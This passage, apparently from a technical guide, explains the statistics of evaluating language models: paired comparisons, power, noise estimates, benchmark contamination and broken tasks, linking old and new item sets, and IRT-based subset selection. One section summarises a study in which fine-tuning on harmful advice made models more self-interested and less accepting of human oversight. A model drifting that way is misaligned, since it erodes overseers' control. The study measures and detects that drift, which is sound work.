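Another evaluator can repeat a test only if the first one wrote down the settings that affect the answers:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider, programming interface and date of each run | The provider may change the model or how it handles requests |
| Temperature, other sampling settings, seed, reasoning effort and maximum answer length | They change which tokens the model produces and where an answer is cut off |
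| Number format, GPU type and count, batch size, software versions and any deterministic mode | They change the rounding |
| Items, prompt template, system prompt, harness version and tools | They determine what the model receives |
| Time limits, retries and the treatment of failed requests | A slow server can turn a success into a failure |
| Starting state of the environment, network access and saved web pages | An agent's result depends on what it finds |
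| Grader version and settings | The same answer can get a different grade |
| Number of runs per item, with the full output and score of each | Others can then estimate *V* and *W* and check the grading |

Rabanser and colleagues report that they limited each task to ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench, and allowed up to three retries after a temporary connection failure. They also report which of OpenAI's two programming interfaces they used.

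Evaluators who use a model over the internet usually can't find out the GPU type or the batch size, and should record both as unknown. The text of a rerun will probably differ from the original, so they should judge the rerun by whether its score agrees with the original score within the expected answer noise.

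## Comparing models and versions on the same or changing items

Suppose the bank is choosing between two chatbots, and both answer the same 500 customer messages. Chatbot A gets 400 right (80%) and chatbot B gets 380 right (76%). Another 500 messages might narrow A's lead or reverse it. To estimate how likely that is, the bank needs to know how many messages only one of the chatbots got right, as well as the two percentages.

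### Subtracting item by item

Let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the two chatbots' scores on item *i*. Each score has four parts:

$$a_i=\mu_A+u_i+v_i^A+\epsilon_i^A,\qquad b_i=\mu_B+u_i+v_i^B+\epsilon_i^B$$

Here μ is a chatbot's accuracy on the whole population of messages, and *u* is how much easier than average the item is for both chatbots. The term *v* is any extra ease or difficulty for one chatbot in particular, and ε is answer noise. A paired comparison subtracts the scores on each item:

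$$d_i=a_i-b_i=(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(v_i^A-v_i^B)+(\epsilon_i^A-\epsilon_i^B)$$

The shared term *u* cancels. If the bank happens to draw many easy messages, both scores rise but the difference between them doesn't. The *paired standard error* is the usual formula applied to the differences:

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

The general rule for the variance of a difference shows how much this helps:

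$$\operatorname{Var}(a-b)=\operatorname{Var}(a)+\operatorname{Var}(b)-2\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)$$

An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance between the two models' scores. This is correct when the models answered different items, and it is unavoidable when their developers publish only total scores. The noise in one model's answers is independent of the noise in the other's, so the covariance comes entirely from the items. It is positive when both models tend to do well on the same items.

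The bank's results look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 350 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

The unpaired standard error of the 4-point lead is 2.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from −1 to 9. The paired standard error is 1.8 points, which gives an interval from 0.5 to 7.5. Pairing therefore turns an inconclusive result into fairly good evidence for A without requiring more test items.

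Only the 80 messages on which the chatbots disagree are evidence that one is better than the other. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either chatbot, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur about 3% of the time. This calculation is called the *sign test*. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows that the paired standard error, the sign test and a bootstrap over items give essentially the same answer. When the items come in clusters, the evaluator applies the clustered formula to the score differences on each item instead of the scores themselves.

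*Adding Error Bars to Evals* shows how statistical significance can change the reading of a results table. In its example, a fictional model, Dreadnought, beats its rival Galleon by about 3 points on both HumanEval and MGSM but loses by 2.5 points on MATH. Only the MATH result is statistically significant, and MATH has 5,000 questions to HumanEval's 164. The paper suggests that a careful analyst would lean toward Galleon, despite Dreadnought's two wins. This goes a little far, because the intervals for the other two benchmarks still include a Dreadnought lead of 6 or 7 points. A nonsignificant result may mean that the models perform equally well or that the test was too small to detect a difference.

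### How many items a comparison needs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as detected. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, which is the *minimum detectable effect*, δ.

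Miller writes ω² for the variance of the true item-by-item differences, and σ² for each model's average answer noise. With *K* answers per item from each model, the squared standard error is (ω² + σ²_A/*K* + σ²_B/*K*)/*n*. Setting δ to 2.8 standard errors and solving for the number of items gives the sample-size formula:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K\big)}{\delta^2}$$

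Suppose two models' chances of success are each spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, with a correlation of 0.5. Each has a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so the variance of their difference, ω², is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. If there is no answer noise, detecting a difference of 3 points requires *n* = 7.85 × (1/12) / 0.03², or about 727 items.

Miller's own figure for this case is 969, because the paper gives ω² as 1/9. That appears to be an arithmetic slip, since 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. His conclusion that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, because most tests do have answer noise. With σ² = 1/6 for each model, as in his earlier example, the requirements are much higher:

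| Answers per item from each model | Items needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,634 |
| 10 | 1,018 |
| No limit | 727 |

The same formula gives the smallest difference that a test of a given size can reliably detect. For the bank's two chatbots, this is 2.8 standard errors, or about 5 points. If A's true lead is 4 points, a test of this size would find it significant only about 61% of the time, so the bank was somewhat lucky to detect it. Estimates that reach significance in underpowered tests also tend to exaggerate the true difference, since smaller estimates don't pass the threshold.

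### Measurements from many pairs of models

Evaluators rarely know ω² and σ² in advance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025, since revised) estimates the noise from existing results. Its *all-pairs comparison* uses question-level grades from many models to compute the paired standard error for every pair on each benchmark. It covers more than 100,000 pairs. Wang plots only pairs with fairly similar scores, because the better model is already clear when the gap is very large.

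On most benchmarks, the noise depended mainly on accuracy. When each model answers each question once, the variance of the paired difference is close to the ordinary variance of one model's score:

$$\operatorname{Var}(a-b)\approx \mathrm{E}[A]\,(1-\mathrm{E}[A])$$

E[*A*] is model A's accuracy. For two models with similar accuracy, an unpaired comparison would have twice this variance. The bank's invented figures fit the rule, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points for 80% accuracy on 500 items. By the same rule, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,400 items at 80% accuracy and 2,200 at 50%.

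Wang explains the pattern with a simple theory in which both models have the same chance *u* of getting a given question right, and *u* follows a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution across questions, where *p* is the average accuracy. This distribution is U-shaped, so most questions are either easy or hard. Its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/2. Subtracting this from the total variance *p*(1 − *p*) leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/2 as each model's average answer noise. The two models' answers are independent, so their noise adds up to *p*(1 − *p*).

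In this theory, all the noise in the difference is answer noise. The hard questions differ somewhat between real models, so some item noise remains. Wang found that it was usually smaller than the answer noise, particularly at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from answers. At that ratio, item noise makes up less than a fifth of the variance, so averaging many answers per question could reduce the number of questions needed by a factor of five or more.

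Repeated runs can improve the precision of a comparison much more than that of a single score. Models largely agree on which items are hard, so subtracting one model's score from another's on the same items removes most of the item noise but leaves the answer noise of both models. This is consistent with the L2-Bench result, in which differences between items dominated, because that result was for single scores.

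HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, shows the combined effect. For two models with about 50% accuracy, Wang gives these figures in percentage points:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaging many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The last column is 1.96 standard errors. For the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it must be about 1.4 times that large, or roughly 16 points in the first row and 3 to 6 in the last. Wang points out that many comparisons in Meta's Llama 3 report would not be significant by the report's own unpaired intervals.

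The gains were larger still for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified. The unpaired analysis did not distinguish them. In the paired analysis, one version led by 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging each question's grades over five successive training checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

The rule has exceptions. When models score near chance on a multiple-choice test, their right answers are mostly lucky guesses, and pairing removes less of the noise. At a temperature of 0.2 on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, item noise exceeded answer noise, although total noise barely changed. Wang uses only tests with right and wrong answers and does not correct for clusters.

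Averaging many answers per question can make a trivial difference between models statistically significant. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and another has a 61% chance. With enough answers per question, the second model scores significantly higher. But if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most frequent answer, both would score 100%.

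### One error bar per model

Leaderboards usually show an error bar beside each model's score, and readers check whether the bars overlap. In the bank's case, A's interval (about 76% to 84%) overlaps B's (72% to 80%), even though the paired comparison finds a significant difference. Error bars can also be too short, like those on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which leave out differences between tasks.

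Replacing these bars with better ones doesn't fully solve the problem, because the uncertainty in a lead depends on which two models are compared, so a single bar for each model can't be right for every comparison. Suppose B and B′ are two versions of one chatbot, and they disagree on only 20 of the 500 messages, 15 to 5 in favor of B. B leads by 2 points with a standard error of 0.9, which is significant. Chatbot C, a different product, disagrees with B on 120 messages, 65 to 55 in favor of B. B again leads by 2 points, but the standard error is 2.2, so the lead is not significant.

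Chatbot Arena combines each model's comparisons with all the others, and CRUXEval compares every model with one reference model. According to Wang, both methods lose information specific to a particular pair of models. He recommends that leaderboards publish their question-level grades, ideally with several answers per question, so that anyone can compute the paired result. Where his rule holds, one error bar per model is a workable approximation, provided readers treat it as the standard error of a difference between two models.

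### Many models and fragile rankings

Comparing every pair of models takes six tests for four models and 190 for 20. If each test uses the 5% level, some differences can look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, and in 19% of the simulations at least one pair appeared to differ. The rate would have been 26% if the six tests were independent, but tests that share a model are correlated.

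The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with six pairs each *p*-value must be 0.83% or lower. This lowered the rate of false findings to 4%. *Holm's method* is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with the Bonferroni threshold, the next smallest with 5% divided by five, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too high.

Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Their accuracy ranged from 24% to 29%. Differences between five of the 15 pairs looked significant, and three remained significant after either correction. Only two of those three were significant under an equally defensible mixed model, because the third had a *p*-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. A result that depends on such a small margin can't settle which of the two AI models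 is better.

Rankings are even more fragile because they order every model whether or not the differences are significant. If two models are truly 1 point apart and the standard error of their measured difference is 1.8 points, the weaker model will score higher in about 29% of tests.

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited his own ranking of eight open model variants. The models had to list the components of a prompt, such as rules and conditions. He ran each prompt two to five times and ranked the models by how closely their lists matched from run to run. To test the ranking, he redrew the set of prompts 10,000 times and ranked the models again on each draw. The lowest-ranked model stayed last in 99% of the draws and the second-lowest kept its place in 86%. The top two kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%.

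The sample sizes explain some of this. The top model's score came from three prompts and the second model's from 22, so the table could not show which model was better. The measure is also strict, since a model that moves by one place counts as having lost its rank.

Some of the results also depended on which round of testing Sarkar used for prompts he had measured more than once, and he had not recorded his rule for choosing. Switching between two reasonable rules changed the results of four of the eight models and the rank of three. It also changed the share of model-prompt combinations with perfect agreement from 28% to 20%. This is one small study of an unusual task, so its percentages don't apply to other leaderboards. But evaluators who have item-level scores can run the same check in minutes, and can report groups of models instead of exact ranks when the order isn't stable.

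### Two versions of one model

When a provider updates a model, evaluators often want to know whether anything has got worse. Kaplan (2026) applies paired comparison to this problem in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, and checked whether they became more self-interested, less accepting of human oversight or more willing to help with harmful requests. For each of the first two traits, he used 30 questions with six paraphrases each and treated each question as a cluster.

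He began with a *null test*, which compares a model with itself. Each version answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. On the self-interest questions, the 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the expected 5%. The null test takes little effort and would expose an analysis that ignores clusters or otherwise understates the noise.

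The smallest change the test could detect depended on how often the model gave the desired answer at the start. One model did so about 95% of the time when it reasoned before answering, and the test could detect a change of about 3 points. With starting rates of 85% and 63%, the smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points. This fits Wang's rule, since *p*(1 − *p*) is small when *p* is near 100%. Results for the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so an evaluator should run both versions on the same set-up.

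For a result of "no change", Kaplan reports an *equivalence bound*, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. If an updated chatbot scores half a point higher than the old one with a standard error of 1.8, the 90% interval runs from −2.5 to 3.5, so the bound is 3.5 points. The bank can then decide whether a change of that size would be acceptable.

Even a precise comparison can miss a change that appears only under other settings. With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice was 1.2 points less aligned on the self-interest questions than one trained only on correct advice, a difference well within the noise. With reasoning off, the two models differed by 30 points. If users can change a setting like this, the evaluator needs to compare the versions under each option.

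Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight because they had shown the clearest shifts among seven traits in a preliminary run. Since he had selected them for those results, he wrote new questions for the main study. Self-interest fell by about 18 points in the preliminary run and 12 on the new questions. Some shrinkage is likely whenever an evaluator follows up the largest of several differences.

### Fixed public items

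Test items that stay public for years leak into training data. *Contamination* means a model saw test items or their answers during training. Pairing doesn't remove its effect, because only the model that saw the item benefits. In the score formula, contamination adds to *v*, which doesn't cancel.

An early way to check whether models had seen a test's items in training was to write a new test that resembled the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public set of math problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, as expected if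 they had seen it in training.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. For example, one task's tests require a function named "get_annotation", although the task description never mentions that name. The percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that its model often failed.

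OpenAI also found evidence of contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much that affected their scores.

Flawed tasks and contamination together distort comparisons more than either does alone. If a task's tests reject every reasonable solution, all models fail it, which only makes the differences between them look smaller. But a model that remembers the required function name from training passes and gets credit for the task. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model without those remembered details might be unable to score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. GPT-5.2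 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. That is slightly more than the whole six-month rise, though OpenAI doesn't show that the rise came from these tasks.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since the reviewers looked only at flagged tasks.

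If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which raises scores, while overly strict tests lower them. Nobody can correct a published score without knowing which tasks the model passed.

A test can change even when its items stay the same. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, runs 484 of the 500 tasks and significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so a rise in scores between January and March of that year could come from the harness. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports that it checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4. Such a check can catch a faulty harness, but it also reproduces any flaws in the tasks.

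### Private items

An evaluator can reduce leaks by keeping the items secret. In July 2026, NIST announced a program called AITE that tests models on datasets their developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST warned against concluding much from the early results, because the program starts with only a few datasets.

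Secrecy protects test items only partly, because running a private item on a model over the internet sends the question to the provider's servers. Outsiders also can't check private items for mistakes, so they depend on the benchmark's owner to find them.

Many errors can stay hidden in a test set, as they did in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems that Epoch AI keeps unpublished. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* described a new version of 338 problems that addressed errors in 42% of the originals. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 original problems and removed 12, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

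The corrections changed the scores even though the models stayed the same. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, says that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. This fits a paired comparison, in which good models usually all lose the same point to a wrong answer key, so the error lowers their scores more than it changes their order. But a chart that compares an old model's score on the first version with a new model's score on the second would make the corrections look like progress. Epoch avoided this for a selection of notable models by publishing their scores on the new version.

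### Refreshed items

New items can't have leaked before anyone wrote them, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones. For example, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

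The models stayed in nearly the same order on the new test sets, and the better ones tended to lose less. If years of tuning on the old test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They had asked people which images fit each label, and accuracy depended heavily on how they used the answers to choose images. Average ImageNet accuracy was about 12 points lower than on the original when they tried to match the original's level of agreement, and about 2 points higher when they chose the images with the highest agreement.

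A drop in scores on new items is weak evidence of contamination on its own, because the new items may be harder. The evidence is stronger when some models drop much more than others that scored similarly on the old items, as in the GSM1k study, since harder items should affect similar models in similar ways.

### Linking old and new sets

Suppose the bank's chatbot scored 80% on the spring items, and an updated version scores 84% on a fresh set in autumn. The bank can find out what caused the rise by running the spring version on the autumn items as well. Let *s̄* be the average score, with the version and the item set as subscripts:

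$$\bar s_{\text{new},\,\text{autumn}}-\bar s_{\text{old},\,\text{spring}}=\big(\bar s_{\text{new},\,\text{autumn}}-\bar s_{\text{old},\,\text{autumn}}\big)+\big(\bar s_{\text{old},\,\text{autumn}}-\bar s_{\text{old},\,\text{spring}}\big)$$

When both the model version and the test items change, running the old version on the new items separates the two effects. For example, a spring version might score 80% on the spring items and an autumn version 84% on the autumn items. If the spring version scores 83% on the autumn items, the update gained only 1 point and the new items were 3 points easier. The estimate of the update's effect is the more precise of the two because it is a paired comparison on the same items. METR separated the effects this way in January with its old and new task suites.

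However, the old version may no longer be available. Sarkar finished his measurements in June 2026, and by August the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models in his ranking and ten of the 15 named in the study. A model still available under the same name may have changed. An old model can also be too weak to help. If it fails nearly every item in both sets, its scores can't show which set is harder.

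An evaluator that can't rerun the old model can fall back on *anchor items*, which are carried over from the old test set to the new one. The bank compares the new version's grades on these items with the old version's stored grades. Suppose it keeps 100 of the 500 messages, and the old version got 79 of them right while the new one gets 81. The estimated gain is 2 points. By Wang's rule, the standard error is about 4 points, so the 95% interval runs from −6 to 10. Exam boards get more information from anchors by using item response theory, which models each item's difficulty, but 100 anchors still provide a limited amount.

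Anchors are also the oldest items in the new set, so they are the most likely to have leaked. If the updated chatbot saw them in training, it will do better on them, and the bank would then overestimate the improvement and conclude that the new items are harder than they are. Keeping the anchors private and replacing some of them each time both help. The stored grades are useful only if the harness and the grader stay the same. Anchors become dated as customers' questions change.

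Storing models' answers can solve part of this problem. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, so he could recheck much of his analysis after the models were gone. If a benchmark's owner corrects a wrong answer key, anyone who stored the models' answers can regrade them. But if the correction changes the question, those answers no longer apply, and the evaluator has to run the old model again.

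## Choosing a smaller set of items that predicts the full score

Testing several templates, repeating answers and rerunning old versions all multiply the number of runs, and a single full run can already be slow. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. One run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours, and developing and monitoring the agent generates tens of thousands of evaluation runs. Evaluators in this position often run only part of a benchmark and estimate the full score.

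### Two stages

The evaluator first selects *n* of the benchmark's *N* items. They then run the new model, called the *target model*, on those *n* items and use its grades to predict its average over all *N*:

$$\hat s=f(s_1,\dots,s_n)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$$

Both stages can make use of *source models*, for which the evaluator already has a grade on every item.

The simplest method needs no source models. The evaluator draws the items at random and reports the average. For a model with accuracy *p* on the full benchmark, and ignoring answer noise, the standard error is:

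$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

The second fraction falls to zero as the subset grows to include the whole benchmark. If the bank's chatbot gets 80% of 500 items right, a random subset of 50 estimates this score with a standard error of 5.4 percentage points. The standard error is 3.6 points with 100 items and 1.8 with 250. More elaborate methods are worth using only if they are more accurate than a random subset of the same size. Most studies report the average absolute error, which for a random subset is about 0.8 times the standard error.

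### Item response theory

Several methods rely on *item response theory* (IRT), which test designers developed for human exams. Its two-parameter form gives the chance that model *m* answers item *i* correctly:

$$p_{im}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The *discrimination* *a* describes how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. Suppose two items have difficulty 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. A model with an ability of −1 has a 12% chance on the first item and 38% on the second. At an ability of 1, the chances are 88% and 62%. The first item separates weak models from strong ones much better. If *a* is 1 for every item, the formula becomes the *Rasch model*, which has the same form as the equation in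 PromptEval.

The evaluator estimates *a* and *b* from the source models' grades, then finds the ability θ that makes the target model's answers most probable. Suppose the bank's chatbot gets an item of difficulty −1 right and an item of difficulty 1 wrong, both with a discrimination of 1. Those answers are most probable at θ = 0. The formula then predicts an 88% chance of a right answer on an unseen item of difficulty −2, and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 2. The evaluator estimates the full score by adding such predictions for all the unseen items to the observed grades and dividing by *N*.

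### Ways to select the items

She and Lin use *difficulty strata*. They fit the Rasch model to earlier runs, sort the questions by difficulty and split the list into equal groups, one for each question the subset will contain. From each group they take the question closest to the group's median difficulty, and they weight its grade by the group's share of the benchmark. Ordinary stratified sampling would draw at random within each group. Because this method does not, most questions have no chance of selection, and evaluators have to measure the error on past runs instead of calculating it from the design.

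*Anchor Points*, a method from 2024, groups items by how past models did on them. (These anchor points are unrelated to the anchor items that link an old test set to a new one.) The evaluator writes each item's past grades as a row of ones and zeros, such as 1, 1, 0, 0 if only the first two of four past models got it right. A clustering algorithm groups similar rows. The evaluator then runs the target model on only the most central item in each group and applies that item's grade to the whole group. If three groups contain 250, 150 and 100 items, and the target model gets the first two central items right and the third wrong, its estimated score is 80%.

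Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, in *tinyBenchmarks*, cluster items by their IRT parameters as well as by past grades. They reduced MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100. According to *tinyBenchmarks*, the average error was below 2%, while clustering by past grades worked well in some settings but could be unreliable. Its most general estimator, gp-IRT, blends the weighted average of the selected items with the IRT prediction:

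$$\hat s=\lambda\,\hat s_{\text{weighted}}+(1-\lambda)\,\hat s_{\text{IRT}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{B^2}{B^2+\sigma^2/(4n)}$$

*B* is the estimated error of the IRT predictions, and σ² is the variance of the grades. The 4 comes from assuming that well-chosen items halve the error of a random draw. With 100 items, a variance of 0.16 and an IRT error of 2 points, the two estimates get equal weight. With 400 items, the weighted average gets 80% of the weight because it uses more real grades.

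*Minimum redundancy maximum relevance* (mRMR) comes from research on choosing variables for a regression. It uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An item is relevant if a source model's grade on it says a lot about that model's full score. It is redundant if its grades largely repeat those of items already in the subset. The method starts with the most relevant item and keeps adding the item with the highest ratio:

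$$g(i)=\frac{I(X_i,Y)}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}I(X_i,X_j)}$$

*X* stands for the source models' grades on an item, *Y* for their full scores and *C* for the items chosen so far. An item that every source model got right has no relevance. If the bank's log contains two questions about the same hotel charge, and every source model got either both right or both wrong, choosing one makes the other highly redundant.

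### Adaptive testing

All the methods so far give every target model the same items. *Adaptive testing* instead picks each item according to the model's earlier answers. It measures how useful an item would be by its *Fisher information*, which in the two-parameter model is:

$$I_i(\theta)=a_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

For a model with an ability of 0, an item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 has an information value of 0.25. The value falls to 0.10 if the difficulty is 2, because the model will almost certainly fail. It rises to 1 if the difficulty stays at 0 and the discrimination is 2. The test then runs as a loop:

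1. Start from a middling estimate of the model's ability.
2. Run the unused item with the most information at that ability.
3. Grade the answer and estimate the ability again.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

The loop keeps choosing items that the model has a roughly even chance of answering correctly, so the percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of the model's ability. Evaluators therefore report the estimated ability or use it to predict the full score. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same loop for safety benchmarks.

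Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested this approach on six language models, using 61 to 94 versions of each saved during training. They estimated the item parameters from 102 other models. They checked the results by measuring how far each model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten items, the average distance was 20.0 places for plain accuracy on random items, 14.1 for IRT ability on random items and 10.1 for adaptive testing. With 500 items, the distances were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3.

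Adaptive choice had a larger effect on the noise between successive saved versions of a model. With 500 items, it cut the measure of this noise from 10.2 to 4.9, while IRT scoring of random items gave 10.9. The number of items needed for the same precision also changed during training. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model needed about 20 items early on and over 80 midway through.

The adaptive tests rarely selected mislabeled items, which tend to have low discrimination. A random draw of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive test. Excluding mislabeled questions helps measure ability, but the result is then not quite an estimate of the published score, which includes them.

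### Results for models similar to earlier ones

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) argue that the prediction stage deserves as much attention as the choice of items. They used published grades from two leaderboards, one with 448 models on seven benchmarks and one with up to 83 models on six. In their main comparison, they picked 30 source models across the range of scores, chose subsets of 5%, 10% or 15% of each benchmark, and predicted the scores of the remaining models.

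They predicted the full score with *ridge regression*, which estimates it as a weighted sum of the grades on the subset and penalizes large weights. The penalty matters because a subset can have more items than there are source models, and infinitely many sets of weights would then fit the source models perfectly. The version of *kernel ridge regression* they preferred also uses products of pairs of grades. It can raise a model's predicted score for solving two particular items together, beyond what each item adds separately, if past models that solved both had unusually high scores.

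On the first leaderboard, with 10% subsets, using the plain average of a random subset to predict the full score gave an average error of 2.8 points. Selecting items with mRMR reduced the error to 1.8 points with ridge regression and 1.5 with kernel ridge regression. mRMR with kernel ridge regression put 8% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% for the random subset. Kernel ridge regression also improved the predictions from subsets chosen with Anchor Points and gp-IRT.

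mRMR had less success when there were very few source models, because it could not reliably identify the informative items. With 15 source models, gp-IRT's broader choice of items gave lower errors. On graded scores such as the quality of a summary, mRMR did not consistently beat the best of 10,000 random subsets.

Selection mattered even less in an earlier study, *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), which compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 items for each target model. Drawing the items at random and applying ridge regression reduced the average error from 4.8 to 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for gp-IRT. Trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the best one reduced the error by only another 0.2 points. Selection did bring a further gain in the study by Bowyer and colleagues, where, with the same kernel regression, the error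 was 1.5 points for mRMR and 1.9 for the best random subset. In both studies, much of the reduction in error came from fitting a regression to past results.

### Stronger models than before

These tests drew source and target models from the same pool, but evaluators often want to test a new model because it may be better than all the earlier ones. Both studies therefore ran a second test, with source models from the lower half of the ranking and target models from the top 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points. Zhang and colleagues used 50 items per benchmark, and Bowyer and colleagues used 10% of the items. A dash means the study's tables give no figure for that method.

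| Method | Zhang: similar models | Zhang: stronger models | Bowyer: similar models | Bowyer: stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Random draw, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | – | – |
| mRMR, kernel ridge regression | – | – | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

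The methods that did best on similar models became the worst or nearly the worst on stronger ones. In the second study, mRMR with kernel ridge regression put 24% of the pairs in the wrong order, twice as many as a random draw did. Widening the source pool to the lower 70% of models reduced its average error only to 7.6 points. Only AIPW, explained below, had a lower average error than the random draw, and the difference was small.

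The structured methods fail because they rely on correlations between past models' errors. Suppose 150 of the bank's 500 items were too hard for every source model. Their past grades are all zeros, so Anchor Points puts them in one group and runs only one of them. A stronger chatbot might solve half of these items, which should add 15 points to its score, but the method will add either 0 or 30. mRMR would probably leave out all 150, because grades that never vary carry no information about the full score. Regression has a similar problem, because even if the new chatbot gets every selected item right, its predicted score tends to stay close to the best scores among the source models.

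IRT has this limit too. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no source model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a stronger model soon reaches those items, which then can't be ranked by difficulty. They recommend regularly updating the item parameters with results from new models.

A new model can also differ from earlier ones without being much stronger. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity of two models as their agreement beyond chance:

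$$\text{similarity}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

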